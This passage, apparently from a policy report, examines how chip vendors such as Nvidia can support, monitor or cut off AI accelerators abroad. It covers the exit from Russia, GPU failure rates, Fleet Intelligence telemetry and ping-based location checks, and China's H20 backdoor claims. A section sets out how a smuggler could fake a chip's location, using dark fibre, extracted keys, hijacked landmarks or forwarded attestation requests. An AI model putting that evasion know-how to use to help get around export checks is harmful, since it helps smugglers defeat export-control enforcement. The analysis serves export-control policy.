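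- On 30 September it told its staff that the Russian office would close by the end of October. The office still had about 240 employees, mostly engineers, and Nvidia offered to move them abroad.

After it suspended shipments, Nvidia had kept its Russian office open to support its employees and their families, the company said in Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia to Cease All Russia Operations as Ukraine War Rages On* (2022).

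Losing the licences had the clearest effect on hardware that Russians already owned. The licensed software, Nvidia Grid, split a server's graphics cards among several players. Andreikovets's *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies*, citing the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that a server with two cards could serve eight players at once with the software but only two without it. The operator lost 75% of its capacity even though both cards still worked. Prices for cloud gaming began to rise.

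The same report warned that supercomputers at Sberbank, Yandex and the telecoms company MTS, which also used Grid, might have trouble. No such failure is on record. If these machines ran AI training on whole GPUs, they could probably have kept running without the licences.

Nvidia's game-streaming service, GeForce Now, kept running in Russia through a local partner. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia's GeForce Now to Shutter in Russia Amid Quality Concerns*, the partner announced that it would close the service on 1 October 2023, almost 19 months after hardware sales ended, because it could no longer meet its quality standards.

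New chips also became harder to get, though the supply did not stop completely. Leave Russia, a project that tracks companies' departures from the country, lists a February 2023 report that a shortage of Nvidia cards might slow Yandex's work on AI and drones. It also lists an October 2023 report of Russian plans to build supercomputers with H100s, which the United States had banned from export to Russia.

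Nvidia apparently never cut off ordinary driver updates in Russia for long, and its customers there were still getting them more than two years after it left the country. On 23 October 2024, users in Russia and Belarus couldn't download GeForce drivers, though Volokita (2024), in *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates for users from Russia*, noted that downloads still worked through a VPN. Access returned the next day, and the cause was presumably a technical error, according to www1.ru's *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (2024).

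Intel reportedly blocked driver downloads in Russia. It later restored them and described access to drivers as part of its warranty obligations, according to an account collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A vendor that has promised to support a product may find it legally awkward to stop, even in a country where it no longer sells.

When Nvidia stopped supplying chip owners in Russia, the harm to each owner depended on how much they had relied on what it supplied. Nobody has reported that Nvidia remotely disabled a chip there.

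### How long an owner could hold out

The owner abroad in the earlier example has 10,000 accelerators and wants to keep training models for three years, but the vendor now refuses to repair the accelerators or supply spares.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 models, provides a rough failure rate. During 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faults in the GPUs' memory. That makes 220 faults:

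- 220 ÷ 16,384 = 1.34% of the GPUs in 54 days
- 1.34% × 365 ÷ 54 = about 9.1% a year

If every fault permanently destroyed a different GPU and the rate stayed constant, the owner would have about 9,100 working accelerators after one year, 8,300 after two and 7,500 after three, or 75% of the original fleet. Meta's figures are slightly inconsistent, because the table gives faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the 419 unexpected interruptions, which would be 126, not 148. Using 126 lowers the yearly rate to about 8%. But the percentage is probably the mistake, since the counts in the table add up to 419 only with 148.

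The owner would also need to move working GPUs between servers to keep the servers full. Accelerators of this kind usually sit eight to a server, so the fleet fills 1,250 servers. If faults struck at random and nobody moved any GPUs, only about 125 servers (0.75⁸, or 10%) would still have all eight GPUs working after three years. Technicians who could move the working GPUs could fill about 940. An owner whose staff couldn't do this would have to write software that tolerates incomplete servers, or leave many working GPUs idle.

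The 75% figure overstates the permanent loss, because an interruption stops a training job and doesn't necessarily destroy a GPU. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, and automated systems handled the rest.

*Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures during training, separates the two more carefully. It defines a "hardware-operable failure" as a fault after which training can resume on the same GPUs without a reset, repair or replacement. It cites data from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes resolved 73%. These figures are too far apart for either to be a reliable basis for lowering Meta's rate. They also include software failures, and a fault that a restart doesn't fix may need only a reset, not repair or replacement.

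Lablup's data illustrate this last possibility. Its 504 B200s had ten GPU faults in 55 days, or about 13% a year if each fault is counted as a dead GPU. But the standard first remedy was to reset the GPU for six of the faults, reboot the server for two, and restart the program for the other two. Ten faults are too few for a precise rate, and a reset doesn't guarantee that a GPU will stay healthy.

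Meta's more recent figures are lower. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in GPUs or their main memory caused 205 of the 678 interruptions. If each server held eight GPUs, such faults would affect about 3% of GPUs a year.

| Source | GPUs | GPU and memory faults | Yearly rate | Left after three years if every fault were permanent |
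|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 220 | 9% | 75% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | 205 | 3% | 91% |
| Lablup | 504 | 10 | 13% | 65% |

An owner under embargo might not be able to match all of Meta's improvement. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the fall in GPU faults partly to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Meta can set a suspicious GPU aside because it has spares. An owner without spares would have to choose between running fewer GPUs and accepting more interruptions.

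Faults also cluster in a few machines. At Meta, seven servers accounted for 37 interruptions caused by corrupted data or numerical errors. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators or software kept a server out of a job. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that machines that have failed once are more likely to fail again, even after repair. Since the same GPU can appear several times in a count of faults, the number of distinct GPUs lost should be lower than the simple calculation implies. The owner could retire the worst servers and use them for parts.

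However, *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If those rates applied to whole servers and the owner could repair none of them, only 16% to 48% would remain after three years. That is too pessimistic for the GPUs themselves, since a server can fail because of a part unrelated to Nvidia, such as a power supply or a storage drive. But the owner needs those parts to work too to keep a data center running.

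None of these studies followed a fleet for three years without support. They cover weeks or months of operation by well-equipped teams, and chips could fail more often as they wear out. A reasonable guess is that the owner would keep most of its computing power throughout those three years, and that losing technical help and new chips would hurt more than GPU failures.

An owner with access to independent repairers could keep even more of its accelerators running. At the 9% rate from Llama 3, the fleet would have about 76 faults a month, well below the 500 chips a month that one Chinese repair company can service. An owner who saw the dispute coming could also stockpile spares. To keep all 10,000 accelerators running for three years without repairing any, it would need about 2,700 spares at the Llama 3 rate, or about 950 at Meta's more recent rate.

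## How vendors can monitor chips and check where they are

A vendor has to identify a smuggler before it can refuse them spare parts or new chips. This is hard because chips often reach a data center through other companies, and the vendor may never learn the final address. Nvidia's main tool for this is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service it first offered to help data-center operators and now also uses against smuggling.

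### What Fleet Intelligence collects

An owner joins Fleet Intelligence by installing a small program, the agent, on each server that contains GPUs. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, an administrator downloads the agent as an ordinary Linux package, creates an enrolment token (a code that links the server to the customer's account) and runs a command that connects the agent to Nvidia's service. The server appears on the customer's dashboard one to five minutes later.

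The agent reports on the server's main processor, memory, disks and network as well as its GPUs. It sends this data to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can view it through a website. Nvidia keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period. Nvidia also plans to gather anonymous data on faults from all its customers and use it to predict failures.

Operators have good reasons to want Nvidia's service. It is free, and a company with 10,000 GPUs needs to know which ones are overheating, failing or sitting idle. Two neoclouds, Lambda and IREN, tried the service before its general release.

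Nvidia has published the agent's source code. A customer can read it to see what the agent collects, or have the agent write a sample of its output to a local file. But the data go to a service on Nvidia's computers, and the agent's code doesn't show how Nvidia analyses them or what other information it combines them with.

Nvidia calls the agent read-only because it reports on the server without changing any settings. Nvidia chose this design, but the server doesn't require it. An administrator can lower a GPU's clock speed with nvidia-smi, so another program with an administrator's rights could do the same. If Nvidia added such a function to a later version of the agent, customers who read the code would probably notice and could decline to install that version.

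Attestation makes it harder for a dishonest owner to fake some of this information. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent collects measurements of the GPU's firmware, signed with a certificate on the GPU. Nvidia's attestation service checks them against its reference values and returns a pass or fail.

A GPU passes only if it is genuine and its firmware is unaltered and up to date. Nvidia could therefore also use the daily check to see which owners haven't installed its latest firmware, which is useful to a vendor that can't install updates itself.

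Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but supports attestation only on the last two. The H100, a Hopper chip, can produce signed attestations, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't use them, so its evidence about an H100 is easier to fake. This gap is significant because many of the banned accelerators in China are H100s.

### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as optional software that customers would install themselves. In the same post, it again denied that its GPUs contained tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026. By early November, Nvidia was reportedly requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use it if they wanted official partner status.

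On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States, to support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also keep checking chips at customers' sites. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the announcement was a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

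Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no start date for the rule and did not list the GPU models covered or explain what would happen to a neocloud that refused. Nvidia also didn't say whether BIS would receive data outside an audit, or whether the rule covers GPUs that neoclouds already own.

Nvidia also gave no total to compare with the 100,000 or more GPUs that the service covers. For scale, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had developed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

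Nvidia's public documents don't explain how the service checks a chip's location. The user guide describes "compute zones", which group machines by data center, state or country. But the customer assigns each machine to a zone by hand, so a customer who moved a server from Singapore to Shenzhen could leave it in the Singapore zone.

Press accounts of the method differ:

- *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, a Reuters report from December 2025, cites an Nvidia official. The software would measure the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and would locate a chip about as well as other internet-based services can.
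- EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service combines this delay with telemetry and other technical measurements.
- Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, describes "hardware-level location tracking".
- The American congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia told him privately that it could locate its chips, according to Βλαχάκης (2026), in *NVIDIA*, an article on the Greek site Techblog.

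Signal delay is the most likely method, because an Nvidia official described it. The description of hardware tracking is hard to reconcile with software that customers install on their servers, although attestation relies on a key inside the chip.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip because its signals are too weak to get through a data center's walls, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The signals can also be faked for as little as $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS also considers methods based on phone towers and wifi routers too easy to manipulate. It prefers to time how long a chip takes to answer a message, because no answer can travel faster than light and the delay therefore limits how far away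 the chip can be.

A secure version of the check would have three steps:

1. A landmark, a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its own key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the reply took.

The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents the owner from preparing a signed reply in advance.

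Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 200*t* km. It had to go out and come back, so the chip is at most half that distance away:

maximum distance = 200*t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* km

Suppose a neocloud says that a server is in Singapore, and the landmark is in Singapore too.

| Reply time | Maximum distance | Where the chip could be |
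|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | Singapore and nearby parts of Malaysia and Indonesia |
| 5 ms | 500 km | As far away as Kuala Lumpur |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | As far away as Jakarta |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | As far away as Shenzhen |

A landmark server in Singapore would wait at least 26 milliseconds for a reply over fibre from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A reply in 2 milliseconds would therefore rule out China, but it wouldn't show whether the chip is in Singapore or just across the border in Malaysia.

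The chip is usually much closer than the formula's maximum because cables don't run in straight lines, routers hold messages briefly, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If a chip 20 km from the landmark takes 2 milliseconds to answer, the formula shows only that it is within 200 km. According to IAPS, delay methods are accurate to roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions.

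More landmarks narrow the area where the chip could be, because it must lie within the maximum distance from each one. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

On existing chips, this kind of check would probably need the vendor's help. The chips already have the hardware to communicate, but they would need a firmware update to answer landmarks securely, and only the vendor can sign one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version of the check has already worked on H100s.

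### How an owner might fake a location

Suppose the neocloud has secretly moved its server to Shenzhen, but still says it is in Singapore. It could put an ordinary computer in Singapore to receive the landmark's message immediately. But that computer doesn't have the chip's key, so it would have to forward the message to Shenzhen and wait at least 26 milliseconds for the signed reply. The neocloud could delay the reply further, but this would only increase the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark.

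An owner can therefore make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is close to the landmark, while a slow reply is weak evidence that it has moved, since a congested network could also cause the delay. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues that a suspiciously large search area would be a warning sign. This is reasonable if a chip that used to answer in 2 milliseconds starts taking 30, but someone would still have to investigate.

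Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless warn that an owner could shorten the reply time with dark fibre, which is private cable that avoids the delays of ordinary internet traffic. This can make a chip seem nearer if the landmark converts time into distance using the typical speed of internet traffic, but not if it uses the speed of light in fibre, which a private cable can't exceed.

For example, suppose an ordinary message takes 40 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen, 2,600 km away, and back. A service that had learned this would assume 65 km of distance for each millisecond. If the owner used dark fibre to cut the round trip to 30 milliseconds, the service would place the chip 1,950 km away, 650 km too close. The Nvidia official's comparison with other internet-based services suggests that Fleet Intelligence might use typical speeds, and so might have this weakness.

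Signals can travel faster than light does in ordinary fibre. Radio links and hollow fibres come close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious calculation would therefore allow 150 km of distance per millisecond of reply time instead of 100. A 2-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 300 km of the landmark, which still rules out China.

The owner has other ways to cheat, which don't involve faster signals:

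- It could extract the key from the chip and put it in a computer in Singapore. That computer could then answer as if it were the chip. This would probably take a well-equipped laboratory.
- It could take over a landmark and make it report false times.
- It could exploit a check that times the wrong message. If the landmark timed ordinary traffic from the agent, a computer in Singapore could answer quickly and forward only the attestation requests to Shenzhen. Nvidia hasn't published enough detail to show whether its service prevents this.

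A smuggler may not need any of these methods. Chips can't respond while they are in a crate, so the check can't detect a diversion during shipping. If the smuggler never connects them to a landmark, the vendor won't notice unless it knows when those particular chips should have started reporting.

### CSET's comparison of the methods

The most thorough comparison of ways to locate AI chips is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In it, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen consider five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections of chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS and a method based on signal delay, which CSET calls "ping-based location verification".

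CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips inspections and signal delay would each detect per dollar. Inspections did not detect more chips per dollar than signal delay in any scenario, Tavenner reports in her interview with Feldgoise. Signal delay also becomes relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows, because a landmark can check more chips without the need for more inspectors. However, a method can detect more chips per dollar and still miss many smuggled chips.

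CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". Other estimates are small relative to the price of the chips. IAPS estimated that a simple software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If a system covered only the 100,000 GPUs now in Fleet Intelligence, the landmarks would cost $25 to $125 per GPU each year, while a data-center GPU can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

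CSET is less optimistic about the benefits. It expects location verification to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but believes the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. One is that a check can, at best, place a chip within about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News's account of the research. By the formula above, even that accuracy requires the delays from routers, indirect cables and signing to total no more than about a third of a millisecond. A smuggler could move a chip between neighbouring data centers without the check detecting it, but not from Singapore to Shenzhen.

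Avellar and Grunewald are more positive, rating signal delay as highly effective and not invasive. They also rate random return requests as highly effective, while CSET finds inspections by mail insufficiently secure. In their version, BIS would pick a chip's serial number at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or similar office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. But staff there would still have to recognise a replica, or a different chip with the right serial number.

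The two groups agree that signal delay should guide inspections, not replace them. Inspectors can also be deceived. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had helped smuggle servers to China and fooled inspectors with non-working replicas, which carried labels and serial numbers copied from the real machines. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

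A replica like that would fail an attestation check because it has no working GPU to sign the reply. An inspector examining a building can find things a landmark can't, such as empty racks or chips that have never been connected. Using both methods would make the smuggler's job much harder.

CSET also recommends that a trusted third party certified by BIS, rather than the vendor, operate the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence, and it could lose a customer by discovering a diversion. But it already has the customer relationships and the signing key, so it can start sooner than a new organisation.

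Whoever runs the system needs a record of where each chip is supposed to be. CSET wants one organisation to keep that record even when a chip changes hands several times. Without it, a landmark can establish that a chip is near Singapore, but no one can tell whether it is supposed to be there.

### What the vendor can do with the information

Suppose a neocloud in Singapore has enrolled 10,000 GPUs, and 2,000 of them stop reporting. Fleet Intelligence shows Nvidia which ones are missing and when they last connected. The neocloud says it has put them in storage. Nvidia asks to see them, and the neocloud keeps postponing the visit.

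Nvidia now has a reason to cancel the neocloud's next order, end its partner status and report it to BIS. But if the 2,000 GPUs are already training a model in Shenzhen, Fleet Intelligence gives Nvidia no way to stop or slow them.

The information could also create obligations for Nvidia. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a vendor generally isn't responsible when someone else resells its chips, unless it knows that the reseller intends to divert them. But BIS requires exporters to investigate "red flags" and forbids them from avoiding information that might reveal a problem. A vendor that sees 2,000 GPUs disappear from its dashboard would find it harder to claim that it had no reason to be suspicious. If it kept selling to the neocloud without asking questions, its records could be used as evidence against it.

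Location also doesn't reveal who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this objection to location checks, including those in proposed American legislation. A Chinese company could rent GPUs in Malaysia from a neocloud and use them over the internet, and they would all pass a location check. Telemetry might show that 5,000 of them had been working at full capacity for six weeks, which would suggest a large training run. To learn who was paying for it, Nvidia would have to ask the neocloud for its customer records.

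The same telemetry has commercial value. If a neocloud's GPUs are busy almost all the time, it will probably need more soon, and a vendor that knew this could bargain harder over the price. If they are mostly idle, the neocloud may be in financial trouble. Nvidia isn't known to have used Fleet Intelligence this way, but a customer can't verify that by reading the agent's code.

### Consent as a condition of purchase

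In its August 2025 post, Nvidia defended monitoring done with the user's knowledge and consent. Fleet Intelligence meets the knowledge condition, since Nvidia has announced what the service does, published the agent's code and left installation to the customer. It is therefore not a backdoor in the sense of a hidden means of access.

Nvidia now requires the service, so it is harder to say whether the customer consents. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells GPU servers and has a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin said that if promising to install the tool would help his customers get approval for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it". He seems quite willing to install it, but he would be doing so to get the GPUs.

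Conditions of sale are common, and buyers who accept them usually do so by choice. A neocloud placing its first order can consider monitoring as one of the terms of the sale, and could buy from AMD instead. A foreign neocloud in CoreWeave's position has much less choice, because its customers' contracts specify Nvidia GPUs and refusing would mean giving up much of its business.

The argument that a neocloud consents to monitoring is weakest for chips it already owns. A neocloud that bought 10,000 GPUs in 2024 did so before Fleet Intelligence existed. If Nvidia now requires it to enrol those GPUs before it can buy more, Nvidia is adding a condition to a completed sale. The neocloud may still agree, but mainly because it fears losing future supply.

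The neocloud's customers may have no say in whether the agent runs. A company that rents a GPU to train a model doesn't install the agent and may not know that Nvidia can see how hard the machine is working. Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the machine and its state, so the tenant's model and training data should stay private, but Nvidia might still learn the timing and scale of its training runs.

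Consent still gives owners some protection, because they can remove the agent and their GPUs will keep working. But removing it would risk their next order from Nvidia. Smugglers who buy through intermediaries don't face that risk, so requiring the agent puts the most pressure on companies that want to remain customers.

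## China's allegations about the H20 and Nvidia's denial

A few months before Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, Chinese regulators asked whether the company could already track its H20 chips and shut them down. The H20 is a data-center accelerator that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules.

The H20 is a weaker version of the H100. *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), by Yuyuantiantan, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, puts its overall computing power at about 20% of the H100's. Wang Xinxi, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, thought Huawei's Ascend 910B had already overtaken the H20 in computing power, and that Chinese companies still bought the H20 only for its higher bandwidth and because it runs CUDA programs.

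### From the April ban to the August denial

Nvidia had sold the H20 in China since late 2023, according to *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025). The Trump administration blocked sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Nvidia then ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC.

The decision to resume sales had critics in both countries. Senior Democratic senators wrote that the H20 would give China capabilities that its own chips could not. In China, suspicion grew after American officials called the H20 outdated and argued that selling it would slow Huawei's growth, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) recounts. The dispute then moved quickly:

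- On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors. It suggested Chinese chips for the most sensitive work.
- Later that month, the White House published an AI plan that recommended exploring location checks for advanced chips.
- On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks and submit supporting documents.
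- The same day, Nvidia denied having backdoors in its chips that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them".
- On 5 August, it published the longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs expected that even if the CAC found violations of the laws it cited, it would fine Nvidia at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a trivial amount for the company.

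A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023, and Micron failed it 51 days later. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying from it. The CAC did not announce a review of Nvidia, but Nvidia had good reason to fear one.

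### What the regulator claimed

The CAC made three claims in its short statement:

1. American lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to include tracking and location features.
2. American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature.
3. The H20s sold in China posed backdoor risks, which Nvidia had to explain.

The lawmakers had indeed called for tracking. In May 2025, members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. Congress had not passed it by the time of the summons (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

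The claim about the H20 itself was vaguer. The CAC asked Nvidia to explain a risk but did not say it had found a backdoor. Translations also differ on the kind of risk. Geopolitechs has "vulnerabilities and backdoors", while Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) has only "backdoor security risks". A vulnerability can be accidental, so Nvidia could honestly deny having backdoors even if its chips contained undiscovered flaws.

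The claim about American experts connected the other two by suggesting that Nvidia already had what the lawmakers wanted. But the CAC did not name the experts. In *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025), the German technology site Heise questioned who they were and said it knew of no confirmation that such technology existed.

### The congressman behind the claim

The most likely source is the congressman Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips. The state broadcaster CGTN's report on the summons, *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), placed a remark by Foster directly after the claim about experts. Yuyuantiantan later wrote that Foster had called the technology mature.

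Foster had made the remark in an interview for Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (5 May 2025). He said that technology for tracking chips after their sale was readily available, and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. But Reuters added that the technology was not widely used, and its only example was Google, which reportedly tracked its own chips in its own data centers. Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them.

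Remote shutdown was further from being implemented. Foster wanted a rule that would stop chips from starting without a proper export licence. Reuters described this as technically harder than checking locations, and Foster said only that it was time to discuss with chip makers how they might do it. Foster again presented time-limited licences as a proposal in a talk later that month, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025).

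Foster's remarks therefore give the CAC some support on tracking, since the chips contained many of the necessary parts. They give it almost none on shutdown, because he was describing a law he wanted rather than a switch Nvidia had built.

Yuyuantiantan also cited a report on "on-chip governance" by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. According to Yuyuantiantan, the report found that AI chips on sale already had many of the functions this would require, though some were not yet active. Those functions presumably include signed firmware and keys stored on the chip. An off switch could use both, but a chip can have them without an off switch.

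### How a backdoor in the H20 might work

On 10 August, Yuyuantiantan described several ways Nvidia could put a backdoor in the H20. Nobody had reported finding any of them in the chip.

- An extra circuit in the part that manages power could cut the supply, or make the voltage unstable, after a set time or at a certain temperature.
- The startup firmware could check the chip's location or authorisation and refuse to start it.
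- An update to CUDA or the driver could carry an instruction that activated a hidden function.

Yuyuantiantan's simplest example is a chip that shuts itself down after 500 hours of use. The H20s already in China were unlikely to work this way. A chip that runs continuously reaches 500 hours in less than 21 days, and Chinese companies had been using H20s for well over a year, so they would have noticed the shutdowns. A timer set for several years or for a particular date would be harder to rule out.

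The other two methods are more plausible because they rely on Nvidia's existing control of the firmware and drivers. But unless the hidden function was there from the start, an owner would still have to install it.

Yuyuantiantan also argued that the H20 would be a convenient chip to sabotage. Nvidia sold it almost exclusively in China, so disabling every H20 would hardly affect anyone else. This reasonably answers one part of Nvidia's post, which lists MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars that contain its GPUs. A kill switch in all of Nvidia's products would endanger those machines, but one in the H20 alone would mostly threaten Chinese data centers.

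### Nvidia's arguments against kill switches

Nvidia argued that a kill switch would be a mistake whoever asked for it, mainly because it would create a single point of failure. If one secret command could stop a million chips, a hacker who learned it could stop them all. Security engineers normally layer several safeguards so that no single flaw can break a system. Nvidia pointed to Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that governments and companies worked together to remove after researchers discovered them. It thought it would be perverse to add a new weakness on purpose.

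This is a strong objection to a universal kill switch. It applies less strongly to Nvidia's firmware signing key, but that key is also a single secret that a thief could misuse. Nvidia's post doesn't mention that risk.

Nvidia gave the Clipper chip as a historical example. In 1992, AT&T launched a device that encrypted business phone calls. The American government wanted the device to use a chip with an encryption method from the National Security Agency (NSA), and it introduced that chip, Clipper, in 1993. Clipper relied on key escrow, in which someone keeps a spare copy of the decryption keys so that officials can listen to calls. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, and many people distrusted it. The project ended in less than three years, according to Yuyuantiantan.

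Clipper shows how built-in government access can put customers off a product, which is the commercial risk that Nvidia faced in China. The technical comparison is looser, because someone who misused the Clipper keys could have listened to private calls undetected, while the use of a kill switch would be noticed almost immediately, though possibly after doing far more damage.

Clipper also complicates Nvidia's use of the word "backdoor". Nvidia starts its post by objecting to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. But it also calls the access Clipper gave the government a backdoor, although the government had announced Clipper publicly. By that standard, a control can be a backdoor even if everyone knows about it. Yuyuantiantan claimed, without giving evidence, that the episode taught the American government to arrange its backdoors quietly.

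Nvidia's last argument answered people who had compared a GPU kill switch to the features that let owners find or erase their phones remotely. Nvidia said that those features are optional and controlled by the user, whereas a kill switch built into a chip would be permanent. It described its own monitoring and update tools as optional too, but that became harder to defend once it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

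### What the denial covers

Nvidia's two denials differ slightly. On 31 July it denied that its chips have backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. On 5 August it denied that they have any backdoors, kill switches or spyware. The table compares these denials with the different things people might mean by a backdoor or kill switch.

| Possible meaning | Is it known to exist? | Does Nvidia's denial cover it? |
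|---|---|---|
| Hidden remote access to the chip | No | Yes |
| A hidden timer that needs no outside signal | No | Probably, but only in the August version |
| The power to sign firmware | Yes | No |
| Telemetry that the customer installs | Yes | No, Nvidia defends it |
| Software that slows down without a licence | Yes | No |
| An accidental flaw that lets an attacker in | Likely in any complex product | No |

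Nvidia's denial is clearest about hidden remote access. Both statements would be false if Nvidia could secretly connect to an H20 and stop it.

It is less clear whether Nvidia's denials cover a hidden timer. A chip that stops itself on a date chosen at the factory does not give anyone remote access, so the July statement could be true of a chip with one. Yuyuantiantan nevertheless called this "remote shutdown". Most people would also call it a kill switch and would feel deceived if Nvidia did not. But the August post describes kill switches as controls that can *remotely* disable a GPU, so a lawyer might argue that a timer is not one.

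The H20 is a Hopper chip like the H100, so Nvidia presumably signs its firmware too. This control is consistent with both denials, because Nvidia has documented it and it gives the company no remote connection to the chip. But even if the denials are true of every H20 already sold, Nvidia could later release firmware that slows those chips down.

Nvidia's vGPU licensing is the closest thing to a kill switch that the company has publicly acknowledged, because a virtual machine without a licence eventually can't use CUDA. This doesn't contradict Nvidia's denial, since the restriction is in the software and Nvidia documents it, but the practical effect might be much the same for a Chinese cloud company that lost its licences.

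According to Chen's sources close to the regulator, the CAC also seems to have been concerned that the United States might one day threaten China by disabling Nvidia's chips remotely. Nvidia's denial in 2025 that the H20 had a kill switch could not resolve this concern, because the company could not promise what Congress would require of its chips in later years.

### What an inspection could find

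Neither side has published technical evidence that settles the matter. The CAC's statement contains no measurements, firmware code or photographs of a suspicious circuit. According to a reader's comment below Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), this lack of detail made Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, doubt that there was a deliberate backdoor. Nvidia named independent validation as part of good security, but its post included no independent inspection of the H20.

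People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded that Nvidia provide "convincing security proofs", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Inspectors could provide some useful evidence, though probably not a proof:

- They could grind a chip down layer by layer, photograph its circuits and look for anything that shouldn't be there. They would need Nvidia's designs, or a chip they trusted, to know what should be there.
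- They could read the firmware's source code, compile it themselves and check that the result matches the file that Nvidia distributes.
- They could record all the traffic between a working chip and its host computer, and look for messages that nobody could explain.
- They could run chips for months with the host's clock set forward, in case something happened on a particular date.

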